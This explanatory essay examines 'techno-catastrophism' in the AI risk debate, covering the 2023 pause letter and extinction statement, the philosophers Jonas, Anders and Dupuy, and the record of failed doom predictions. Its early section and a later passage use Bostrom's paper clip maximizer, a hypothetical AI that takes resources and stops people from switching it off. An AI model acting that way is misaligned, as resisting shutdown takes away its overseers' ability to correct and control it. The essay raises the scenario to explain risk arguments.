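# Techno-Catastrophism and Its Effect on AI Risk Assessment and Governance

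## What techno-catastrophism means

Techno-catastrophism is the tendency to expect civilisation-scale disaster from technology and to set priorities accordingly. Labels of this kind usually come from critics. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), critics see the tendency as a bias. They argue that people who expect catastrophe overestimate its likelihood, trust engineers to prevent it and lose sight of the harm that AI already does. Others reply that fear of catastrophe can be a reasonable response to the evidence, and that complacency is the more common error.

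### Basic vocabulary of AI risk

Most fears of an AI catastrophe concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for worrying about it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) credits that book, more than any other, with making the subject respectable.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, or what is good. Bostrom's "paper clip maximizer", which The Conversation's *AI is an existential threat* calls a famous scenario, illustrates why this might be hard. Suppose engineers give a superintelligent system the single goal of making as many paper clips as possible. People and their farmland consist of matter that could become paper clips, and people might switch the system off, which would mean fewer paper clips.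 A system that pursued its goal competently would therefore take these resources and prevent people from switching it off, even though it has no hostility to them. The danger in this scenario comes from combining great capability with a badly chosen goal.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers very large-scale harm, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one.

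P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Some people use the term more loosely. The Conversation, describing the term as it spread in 2023, defined it as the probability of "a large-scale catastrophe", so two people who give the same figure may be answering different questions. The figure is also easy to misread. Someone with a P(doom) of 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that no such catastrophe will happen.

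### The letter and the statement of 2023

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* traces public worry about AI to 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Max Tegmark and others raised concerns. Two short documents brought this worry into politics in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The earlier one was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories would not agree. They cited both near and distant dangers, from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signers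 included Yoshua Bengio, one of the two most cited computer scientists in the world. His institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The laboratories did not pause, although the letter had drawn more than 30,000 signers by the following year, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024).

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* counted over 350 initial signers and reported critics' objection that AI was already doing harm through exploited labour, stolen data and the use of resources. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*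 (2023), the signers included Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, partly answered the critics by naming malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks that society had to deal with at the same time.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisers kept the sentence short because many people found it awkward to voice concern about the most severe risks. A succinct text was meant to "open up discussion" and let worried experts see how many others agreed. An announcement on a discussion forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject into the "overton window", the range of opinions that the public treats as acceptable. The plan seems to have worked. Ted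 Lieu, a US congressman, signed the statement, and in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is much stricter, asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute lists more than 134,000 signers.

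### History of the word

Catastrophism about technology is older than these documents and at first had nothing to do with AI. In *Catastrophic Technology*, the political theorist Caroline Ashcroft uses "technological catastrophism" for a current of mid-twentieth-century thought that included Hannah Arendt, Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Günther Anders. Most of them had lived through total war, several had fled the Nazis, and all wrote under the threat of nuclear weapons.

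These thinkers shared a view about technology in general. As Ashcroft explains in *'Totalitarian' Technologies and the Transformation of the Political World* (Blog of the APA, 2026), they rejected the common belief that a technology is a neutral instrument whose effects depend on its users. By "technology" they meant a modern practice, the drive to find the most efficient method in every area of life, and they held that this practice serves its own expansion and escapes human control. They thought modern technology was destructive from the start and that the atom bomb merely made this visible. They leaned towards fatalism, or at least held that only a radical change in modern society could avert the disaster. Ashcroft calls the idea too deterministic and observes that politics has not given way to totalitarianism as they predicted, but she thinks they were right to deny that technology is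 neutral.

How far this current of thought belongs to the Cold War is debatable. In the Oxford Political Review's *The Politics of Technological Pessimism* (2026), a review of Ashcroft's book on these thinkers, Jesse Roberts points out that Mumford published *Technics and Civilisation* in 1934 and that Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer wrote most of their *Dialectic of Enlightenment* between 1941 and 1944. Roberts also notes that the writing was one-sided, with hardly any mention of technology's material benefits.

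Writers have used the term "catastrophism" on its own both critically and approvingly. In *For a ruthless criticism of all that exists*, the French writer Semprun used it to complain that pictures of a hypothetical catastrophe hide the disaster already under way. Critics of AI warnings now make the same complaint about predictions of an AI catastrophe. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, by contrast, recommends an "enlightened catastrophism" as a way of thinking about the future.

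"Techno-catastrophism" has no settled definition in relation to AI. Searches of the web, news, Wikipedia and academic preprints, some of them in French, Spanish and Italian, found no writer who applies the term to AI, though an isolated use may well exist. Critics use related words to make different accusations. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour accuses AI insiders of "doomsaying" for commercial reasons. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, uses the same word but objects that it draws attention away from data centres and military AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) criticises "corporate alarmism" for giving industry insiders authority at the expense of democratic debate. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) uses the term "techno-apocalypses" and suggests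 that the public has an appetite for them. Someone could expect a catastrophe without fitting any of these accusations, so the parts of the definition need to be examined separately.

### Three separable claims

Techno-catastrophism in its full form combines three claims:

- Disaster is the expected result of advanced technology.
- The worst case should set priorities.
- The remedy is technical mastery.

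The three parts of techno-catastrophism differ in kind. The expectation of disaster is a forecast, which can be assessed using facts about technology and history. Giving priority to the worst case is a decision rule, and its merits depend on what could be lost and what precaution would require giving up. Trust in technical mastery is a causal claim that engineering is what would remove the danger.

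"Expected" can have two meanings here. In the plain sense, people expect an outcome when they think it more likely than not, so someone with a P(doom) of 10% does not expect disaster. In the conditional sense, people expect disaster unless society changes course. Those who give a conditional warning may hope that others will act on it and prevent the disaster.

A fatalist accepts only the forecast of catastrophe. Someone who believes that machines will destroy humanity whatever anyone does has no reason to spend money or pass laws to prevent it, and no faith that engineers can. The mid-century critics in Ashcroft's book came close to this position, but most stopped short of it. They saw more technology as the problem and wanted a political remedy. According to Roberts's summary of the book, they thought that only revolutionary changes in society and its underlying philosophies could meet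 the danger.

People can give priority to the worst case without expecting it, as householders do when they insure against fire. The 2023 extinction statement commits its signers to little more than giving the worst case priority. It contains no probability, so a signer who put the chance of extinction at 1% could have agreed with all of it. The pause letter did not rest on a forecast of doom either. It states that humanity "can enjoy a flourishing future with AI", and its proposals include new regulators, independent audits and liability for harm, as well as technical safety research.

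Finally, someone can trust in technical mastery without expecting catastrophe. Ashcroft's *Techno-optimists will doom us all* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an optimist who believes there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology".

The mixtures matter because critics often apply one label to people who disagree about what to do. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, describes a coalition that fears extinction and tries to slow AI down. Salon (2024) describes people with the same fear who helped found AI companies, funded them early or went to work for them. An objection to technical fixes (engineering remedies for problems with partly social or political causes) may count against people who build AI to make it safe, but it has little force against those who want AI stopped. Likewise, a long record of failed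 prophecies may lower the probability of disaster, but it does not settle whether a small probability deserves attention.

### Neighbouring terms

Techno-catastrophism differs from technophobia, which is fear or dislike of technology itself, often including its everyday forms. An engineer can enjoy working with AI and still think it will end badly, while someone who hates smartphones may expect them to cause only minor harms, such as rudeness.

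"Doomerism" originally meant hopelessness. In 2008 the word circulated among people who expected society to collapse when oil ran short, and it later spread to climate change. By June 2023 it was also being applied to AI, as in the *Atlantic* article "AI Doomerism is a Decoy", which *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) cites. Many of the people whom critics now call AI doomers still have hope, since they campaign for a change of policy.

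Techno-catastrophism is a set of beliefs, whereas a technopanic is an exaggerated public reaction to a new technology. The Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* uses the term "technopanic" from a 2013 article by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. It acknowledges that a technology can be harmful even if the reaction to it is a technopanic, and that many critics of AI have made levelheaded arguments.

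Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority today. It is a view about value and doesn't imply any forecast about AI. A longtermist may worry more about engineered pandemics than about AI, while someone with no interest in the far future may fear what AI could do to people alive now.

The precautionary principle is that lack of proof does not justify inaction where serious harm is possible. It resembles giving priority to the worst case, but it applies equally to moderate harms, such as those of a food additive. The pause letter is precautionary in this sense, since its signers wanted powerful systems developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". They added that they did not want a pause on AI development in general.

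### A test for bias

A bias is a way of forming beliefs that errs systematically in one direction because it responds too little to evidence. A high or low estimate of risk is therefore not in itself a bias, and an observer cannot tell from the number alone how someone arrived at it. The test for bias is whether the person would believe the same thing if the evidence were different.

Three hypothetical people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Anna has read the arguments for and against it and says 10%. Ben also says 10%, because that is what his friends say. Clara says 0% and reads nothing on the subject.

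Suppose an alignment method is tried on a system much stronger than any before it. The method has an 80% chance of passing the trial if AI is going to turn out safe, but only a 20% chance if AI is heading for catastrophe. Anna, whose starting odds of catastrophe are 1 to 9, can use the result to update them by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. A pass is a quarter as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is if AI will be safe, so it cuts her odds to 1 to 36, or just under 3%. A failure is four times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe, so it raises them to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If Anna would revise her estimate in roughly this way, she passes the test. She may still be wrong, because her arguments may contain a mistake she has not noticed, but her error would not be a bias.

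Ben's estimate would stay at 10% after either result unless his friends changed theirs. He could still be responding to evidence indirectly, if his friends follow the research and revise their views. Most people rely on others in this way for most of what they believe. But if his friends just repeat one another, no one in the group is responding to anything outside it. If the group also tends towards pessimism, Ben has the bias that critics of techno-catastrophism describe.

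Clara fails outright, because she would never hear of the trial and would not change her mind if she did. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Her error is towards complacency, but by the definition above it is as much a bias as exaggerated fear.

The test is hard to apply to real people because no one can observe what they would have believed in a different world, but there are indirect signs. People who respond to evidence can usually say in advance what would change their minds, and most have changed them before. A steady estimate does not prove bias, however. If a year's news is about equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, the estimate should stay about the same.

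### The origin of a belief and its truth

Much of the case against AI warnings concerns their origins. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments in disputes about AI risk, records one speaker who attributes talk of existential risk to male anxiety about status and another who likens it to a new religion. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, reads the warnings as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties" and concludes that they should matter less to policy. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, make the milder claim that disputes over AI's future largely reflect differing philosophies of technological change and, to a lesser extent, disagreement about the technology.

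Any of these explanations could be correct without making the warnings false. Anna and Ben both believe that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If the origin of a belief settled whether it was true, the poor origin of Ben's belief would refute Anna's as well. Judging whether a belief is true by its origin is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

How much trust a belief deserves depends partly on where it came from. If Ben says "10%" only because his friends do, and they have no reason for it, then his saying it gives a listener no reason to believe it. Seymour's argument in Jacobin is strongest when limited to this point. When the head of an AI company warns that its product could end the world, the warning also advertises the product's power, so a listener should give it less weight as testimony, though the company may be exaggerating a real danger. The same concern doesn't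 apply to a researcher with nothing to sell, or to an argument that anyone can check.

Explaining why people hold a false belief is useful once someone has shown that the belief is false. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* at least follows that order, dismissing the existential threat as "nonsense with no basis in fact" before it discusses why people repeat it. The dismissal needs support beyond those people's motives, and its support is a list of earlier panics that came to nothing, including the famines and overpopulation that writers predicted in the 1960s and 1970s.

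## The philosophical case for expecting the worst

The philosophers Hans Jonas, Günther Anders and Jean-Pierre Dupuy recommend catastrophism. They argue that people fear technological disaster too little and would be safer if they tried to fear it more. They had nuclear weapons and ecological damage in mind rather than AI. Jonas and Anders mainly defend giving priority to the worst case, while Dupuy also recommends thinking of the disaster as certain.

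### Jonas's heuristics of fear

Jonas (1903–1993) was a German Jewish philosopher who left Germany in 1933, fought against it in the British army and later taught in New York. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, notes that scholars generally trace the theory behind the precautionary principle to Jonas's book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), although Jonas never used the term. A heuristic is a method of finding something out, and Jonas proposed to use fear in this way. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

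- Technological power now reaches the whole human future.
- People cannot reliably foresee the effects of this power.
- Nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity.
- Prophecies of doom therefore deserve more heed than prophecies of bliss.

Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, supported the claim about power by contrasting modern technology with ploughing in Sophocles' *Antigone*. The chorus marvels at people who plough the earth year after year, yet the earth stays unharmed. While nature seemed invulnerable, ethics could cover only people who lived at the same time and dealt with one another, as in the command to love one's neighbour. The effects of modern technology cover the planet, add up over time and are often irreversible, so an action may harm people who do not exist yet. Jonas also expected technology to alter human beings through genetic control, chemical control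 of behaviour and a much longer lifespan.

Jonas thought that people learn how to do things faster than they learn to foresee the consequences. Each innovation also changes the conditions for the next, which makes past experience a poor guide. He concluded that ignorance was itself "a reason for responsible restraint".

Ignorance about the future makes predictions of benefit as doubtful as predictions of harm, so it cannot by itself justify giving more weight to predictions of harm. That preference depends on the moral premise. If humanity forgoes a benefit, it may get another chance, but it cannot recover from extinction. Jonas, as quoted by Dinneen, forbade making either the existence or the essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action". He admitted that he could not prove this principle. It does not follow from Kant's test of morality, which asks whether everyone could consistently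 act on the same principle, because the idea that humanity might end contains no contradiction. Most people would probably accept a ban on gambling with human existence anyway. The ban on gambling with human "essence" is more contestable, since it could rule out a technology such as genetic enhancement even if the technology endangered nobody's life.

Jonas used fear for two purposes, which require different amounts of evidence. The first is to discover what people value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote, and someone who imagines a world of chemically pacified citizens may learn how much they care about autonomy. An imagined disaster is enough for this purpose, however unlikely it is. The second is to decide which technologies to restrain. Likelihood matters here because almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster, and a rule that gave weight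 to every such possibility would forbid almost everything.

His view of what fear could achieve changed. In 1972 he thought that fear worked for dangers close enough to strike the people who felt it, but failed for "the more distant prospects, which here matter the most". By 1979 he thought people had a duty to imagine distant calamities and train themselves to fear them. He mostly trusted ordinary fear to prevent nuclear war, and worried more about a gradual catastrophe from rising production, consumption and population.

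### Anders on making more than we can imagine

Anders (1902–1992), who studied alongside Jonas at Marburg, tried to explain why fear needs training. The first volume of his main work, *The Obsolescence of Human Beings*, appeared in 1956 (Müller and Mellor, *Utopia Inverted*, 2019). The work's central idea is the "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. Schraube explains that the human capacity to create new things has outgrown the limits of emotion, perception and language. A person can picture and mourn the death of a friend, for example, but cannot picture a hundred thousand deaths or feel a hundred thousand times as much grief.

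Anders came to this idea through Hiroshima. According to Aphelis, the bombing left him in a stupor for several years before he could write about it. He later called modern people "inverted Utopians" because ordinary utopians imagine a world they cannot build, whereas "we are unable to visualize what we are actually producing". *Fear of AI is nothing new* quotes this passage and suggests that the popular imagination has failed to grasp AI's future effects.

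The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes Anders's advice to "have the courage to be afraid". He counted fear among the feelings that people are unable or unwilling to realise. If he was right, people usually underreact to danger, rather than overreact as critics of techno-catastrophism claim, and they underreact most to the largest dangers. But his argument concerns the size of a harm, not its likelihood. His demand that fear match "the magnitude of the apocalyptic danger" was reasonable for nuclear weapons, which the United States had already used. It is harder to defend for a disaster that may not be possible, because people could fail to imagine the harm and still overestimate its likelihood.

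### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Dupuy built on both men in his 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*. His "enlightened doomsaying" starts from the observation that people can know about a danger without believing in it. *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* points out that scientists had made the dangers of global warming known for more than a quarter of a century with little result. It also cites Primo Levi's account of European Jews who could not believe in the extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz. On this view, the further research that people demand in the name of the precautionary principle will not overcome disbelief, which is the real obstacle.

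Dupuy blames the disbelief on the way people think about time. They imagine the future as a tree with many branches, put the disaster on one of them and assume that they will end up on another. A probable risk is then only a "risk of risk", a phrase quoted in Books and Ideas. Dupuy thinks expert estimates make matters worse. Zapata Clavería (2018), in *Miedo y riesgo tecnológico en el catastrofismo filosófico*, sets out Dupuy's objection that experts invent probabilities for events with no observable frequency and then manage an unknown danger as if they could calculate it. Dupuy considers even a policy of avoiding the worst case too weak, because the worst case remains just one branch among others.

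His remedy is to treat the disaster as the only possible future. People should imagine themselves living after it and look back on it as something that has happened. The loss then feels real, fear makes them believe what they already know, and they act while they still can.

Dupuy's model is a parable by Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a mourner may wear, and goes into the city. People ask who has died. He replies that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he says "Tomorrow". That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

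### The paradox of the self-defeating prophecy

The carpenter's remark contains a paradox. If nobody heeds a prophecy of doom, it comes true but does no good. If people heed it and prevent the disaster, it turns out false, and they may mock the prophets as alarmists. Jonas thought such mockery unjust, because having been wrong "may have been their merit". Dupuy, quoted in Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox*, names the problem after both Hans Jonas and the biblical Jonah, who announced the fall of Nineveh and then saw God spare the city because its people had repented.

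The simplest solution is to read every warning as conditional, so that a prophet is not wrong if people heed the warning and prevent the disaster. Dupuy gives the example of radio traffic reports, which tell drivers about congested roads partly to keep them away. He accepts that this is the common-sense view of prevention, but he cannot adopt it because a conditional disaster is merely possible, and his central argument is that people do not act on merely possible disasters.

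Treating the future as fixed raises a harder problem. If only one future is possible, nobody can prevent a disaster that belongs to it, and nobody has a reason to prevent one that doesn't, because that disaster was never possible. Dupuy answers that people should see the disaster as "both necessary and improbable". An event becomes necessary only by happening. Oedipus kills his father after a chance meeting at a crossroads, and afterwards the killing looks like fate, but it was not inevitable until he did it. The Philosophical Salon concludes that people should accept the catastrophe as their destiny and then act to undo it.

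This removes the contradiction, but if the disaster becomes necessary only when it happens, it is not necessary today, and a prophet who calls it certain is pretending. Zapata Clavería accordingly describes Dupuy's fixed future as a metaphysical fiction. Anyone who sincerely believed in it would fail the test for bias, because they would expect disaster whatever the evidence. Dupuy's position is easier to defend as an imaginative exercise that people undertake knowingly, like a fire drill.

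Even a useful fiction can distort decisions. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a flood that would cost it 100 million euros, and that a dyke would prevent all the damage. An ordinary calculation values the dyke at up to 10 million. The townspeople will pay up to 100 million, ten times what the risk justifies, if they treat the flood as certain unless they build, but nothing if they treat it as certain whatever they do. Dupuy could reply that the 10% figure is also an invention, and that in practice nobody believes in a flood that has a 10% chance of happening, so a town that relies on such calculations builds no dyke. In that case, exaggerating the risk might bring the town closer to the right decision.

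That reply depends on a psychological claim that Dupuy supports with examples rather than experiments. People who insure their homes against fire do act on a disaster they think is only possible. Inaction on climate change also has other explanations. Someone fully convinced that the planet is warming may still do nothing because cutting emissions costs them money now and mostly benefits others. Thinking of the disaster as fated would not change those incentives.

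### Virilio's accidents

Paul Virilio (1932–2018), a French urbanist who lived through the wartime destruction of Nantes, linked technology to disaster but did not predict a final one. He held that every invention brings its own accident. Radical Philosophy's *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018* quotes his phrase "It is the ship that invents the shipwreck". The accident comes from the technology's success, because a more powerful invention can do more damage. Virilio's examples of catastrophic accidents included Chernobyl and Fukushima, and he proposed a Museum of the Accident and the "dis-invention" of things such as plastic and cars.

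Virilio's principle gives people a reason to expect accidents from any new technology, including AI, and worse ones as the technology grows more powerful, but not to expect extinction, since humanity has survived the accidents of every invention so far. Virilio also disagreed with Dupuy about fear. According to Zapata Clavería, Virilio thought that the media spread collective fears that serve as social control, and that irrational fear keeps people from detecting the true causes of technological problems.

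### Fear of not developing a technology

One objection to Jonas is that fear can be a reason to develop a technology as easily as a reason to restrain it. A society that bans a line of medical research may lack the vaccine it needs in a pandemic. Never building a sufficiently valuable technology could even count as an existential catastrophe, because it might permanently limit humanity's prospects. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) records that Bostrom, who favours using technology to enhance human beings, has criticised Jonas as a conservative thinker.

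The French radicals René Riesel and Jaime Semprun complained in *Catastrophism, Disaster Management and Sustainable Submission* (2008) that fear of global warming helped to promote nuclear power and planetary geo-engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). Someone who began with Jonas's fear of technology could therefore end up supporting more technology.

Jonas has a partial answer. He wanted the best available science to inform people's fears, which rules out many fears. He also presented his preference for caution as a judgement about his own time. Hope and daring should lead in some periods, he wrote, but "Ours is not one of them". A defender can add that a society which waits can usually still build the technology later, whereas extinction is final. This argument works when waiting does little harm. When both building and waiting could end in disaster, people have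 to ask which disaster is more likely, and Jonas thought forecasts were too unreliable to settle such questions.

### Resignation and obedience

A prophecy that people believe too fully may also discourage them from acting. Riesel and Semprun argue that images of a horrifying end encourage resignation, in which people enjoy the present like prisoners whose execution has been postponed. They attack Dupuy by name for rehashing Anders. Dupuy concedes that doomsayers can "succeed too well" and lose sight of their purpose, which is to prompt concerted action. Noah's visitors help him only because they think an ark can still make the prophecy false.

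Jonas tried to guard against paralysis by limiting the role of fear. He called it a useful "first word" in the search for the good, but not the last, and held that hope is a condition for action. Franzini Tibaldeo takes this to mean that fear should inspire the courage to accept responsibility. The philosopher Lars Svendsen is more sceptical and asks how large a role people should let fear play in their lives. Jonas and Dupuy did not test how much fear motivates people and how much it paralyses them, which is an empirical question.

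Riesel and Semprun mainly object that catastrophism trains people to submit. They regard industrial society itself as the disaster, but they object to official warnings that present the future as a free choice and then reduce the choice to obeying the planners or dying. They write that the experts' fears are "in reality nothing but orders". They cite an official pamphlet that taught children to report water leaks and to stop their parents smoking in dry brushland. They also mention that Naples, the capital of a region notorious for toxic waste dumps, banned smoking in public parks in 2007. Such measures discipline individuals and leave the industrial causes of the damage alone. The examples show that fear can serve this purpose, but not that it must, since people who fear a technology can also organise against the government or company behind it.

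Jonas's politics made him vulnerable to the same charge. In 1972 he argued that representative government could not protect future generations, because "the unborn are powerless". In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he discussed benign tyranny, and even deception of the public, as possible responses to an ecological crisis. Critics called him an eco-authoritarian. Franzini Tibaldeo replies that Jonas mentioned tyranny only as the outcome to avoid. Dinneen similarly reads these passages as part of the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten readers into changing voluntarily before someone forces them to. Dinneen's reading protects Jonas's commitment to freedom but weakens his credibility, because if he wrote some passages to frighten people rather than to inform them, readers have to wonder whether he meant his other warnings literally.

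### Relation to AI risk research

*Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018), a Cambridge dissertation that ends with a chapter on AI, compares existential risk research with the post-war work of Anders, Hannah Arendt and Martin Heidegger. Hecker finds that the field draws little on history and political theory, so its researchers tend to believe they are almost alone in having concerns that philosophers discussed decades earlier. He also argues that they turn the future of humanity into a technological optimisation problem.

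Jonas, Anders and Dupuy did not share the trust in technical mastery that critics attribute to techno-catastrophists. Dupuy warns that people who believe it is up to them to save the world may become more arrogant and throw themselves into "a headlong rush toward the abyss". In *Living with Uncertainty*, an essay on nanotechnology written with Alexei Grinbaum, he recalls the mathematician John von Neumann's prediction that engineers would one day feel as helpless before the automata they had built as people do before complex natural phenomena.

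## The argument from failed predictions of doom

Jonas wanted people to heed prophecies of doom more than prophecies of bliss. Critics of AI warnings answer that people have heard many prophecies of technological doom, and civilisation is still here. Their argument is inductive, meaning that it infers what will happen from what has happened before:

- Many people have predicted that some technology would destroy civilisation.
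- None of these predictions came true.
- The prediction of an AI catastrophe resembles them.
- It therefore deserves little credence.

James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CSIS, treats fear of AI as one more in a long line of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". The psychologist Steven Pinker grants in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that some warnings of catastrophe may be sound, but he thinks people are prone to "techno-apocalyptic delusions".

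Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 essay in Palladium is the fullest recent statement of this argument. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War. The closest was the "coal question" of the 1860s, the worry that industry would collapse when coal ran out, but it interested intellectuals rather than the public. He argues that since 1918 people have feared one apocalypse after another: war with ever more powerful weapons, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

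Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and he recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits. He complains that the public's appetite for stories of doom lets weak arguments pass. Anyone who dismisses AI risk on the historical record alone goes further than he does.

### The bomber

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned the House of Commons about the next war, when "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be", above all by air power. Landau-Taylor quotes a similar warning from Clement Attlee in the same year but mistakenly calls him "Prime Minister", an office Attlee first held in 1945. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) correctly describes him as Labour's deputy leader in its account of the 1930s air debates.

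Official forecasts were almost as grim as Baldwin's speech. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, explains how planners made them. In 1924 the Air Staff assumed fifty casualties for each ton of bombs, based on the raids of 1917–18. Officials multiplied this rate by ever higher estimates of the tonnage Germany could drop, and by 1937 most senior civil servants no longer knew where the rate had come from. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed that an attack would last sixty days and might kill 600,000 people. A group of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

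Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the entire war, a tenth of the number the committee had expected in two months. According to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history, a ton of bombs on a large city caused between fifteen and twenty casualties. Germany also dropped fewer bombs than the planners had feared, and shelters and evacuation saved some lives, but the planners' main error was overestimating the casualties per ton. They also underestimated homelessness, which they had hardly considered. Raids drove about 2.25 million people from their homes by June 1941, and the government was unprepared for them.

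Landau-Taylor is therefore right that people greatly overestimated the bomber, but the fear of another war may not belong on a list of failed predictions. The blog Astral Codex Ten counts the Second World War among the prophecies of mass death that came true. Landau-Taylor counts it as a failed apocalypse because civilisation survived, and he estimates that it killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Both classifications are defensible, since the war caused mass death but did not end civilisation. The general worry about air power also held up better than the figures, since a single aircraft could destroy a city less than thirteen years after Baldwin's speech.

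### Population and resources

The biologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) is the clearest failure on the list. According to Landau-Taylor, it led people to expect mass starvation and social collapse in the 1970s. Some countries suffered famines in that decade, but the collapse never came. World population has more than doubled since the book appeared, and food production has grown even faster.

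*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to count as a failed prediction. Landau-Taylor credits it with spreading the fear that industry would run out of metals and poison the planet, and he points out that food, minerals and fossil fuels are far more abundant now. However, the book used a computer model to explore scenarios, and it concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, if trends continued. That date has not passed, though a critic can fairly object that the book underrated new discoveries and substitutes.

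These forecasts went wrong for a similar reason. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, and people find more of it, use less or switch to something else. Forecasters who extended existing trends left this response out. People who expect AI to turn out equally well assume that humanity will adapt to its dangers too. It may, since companies often repair faults in AI systems after discovering them. But a system like the paper clip maximiser would resist attempts to switch it off, an obstacle people do not face when they replace copper. Whether engineers could build such a system by mistake is a technical question that the history of metal prices does not help to answer.

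### Nuclear winter

In the early 1980s, scientists proposed that soot from cities burning in a nuclear war would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and block sunlight for years, causing worldwide famine. Landau-Taylor writes that their models of this nuclear winter "have not held up well to empirical verification". He cites the oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War, whose smoke did not rise as predicted, and Canadian wildfires in 2017, whose smoke cleared faster than the models implied.

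The wildfire evidence is more mixed than this suggests. Yu and colleagues found in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (2019) that the smoke disappeared 40% sooner than a standard model calculated, which supports Landau-Taylor. But they also found that the smoke rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months because sunlight heated its black carbon, a process that nuclear winter depends on. In *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), the nuclear winter researchers Brian Toon and Alan Robock welcomed the result as the first observation of an effect predicted in the 1980s, though Toon allowed that the cooling might be somewhat shorter than models had suggested.

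Scientists still disagree about whether a nuclear war could cool the planet drastically. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), those at universities and civilian agencies mostly find that it could, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. They largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about how much would get there. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) neither confirms nor rejects the theory. It identifies large uncertainties at every step, from the number of warheads fired to the way rubble burns, and notes that many older studies assumed far larger arsenals than now exist.

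Even if the theory is wrong, it is not a failed prediction, because it describes what would follow a nuclear war and no such war has happened. Lewis calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built with the potential for existential catastrophe and says that dismantling them has reduced the danger, so he does not treat the fear of nuclear war as a false alarm. The critics who rely on the record of failed predictions therefore disagree about its most important case.

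### Warnings that people heeded

Some predicted harms stayed small because people acted on the warnings. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported an ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. Landau-Taylor cites the replacement of these gases, along with cleaner air and rivers, as evidence that "the normal operation of industry" could solve such problems. But he also writes that most wealthy countries made the improvements in pollution control compulsory. These cases are examples of Dupuy's self-defeating prophecy, and they support heeding warnings.

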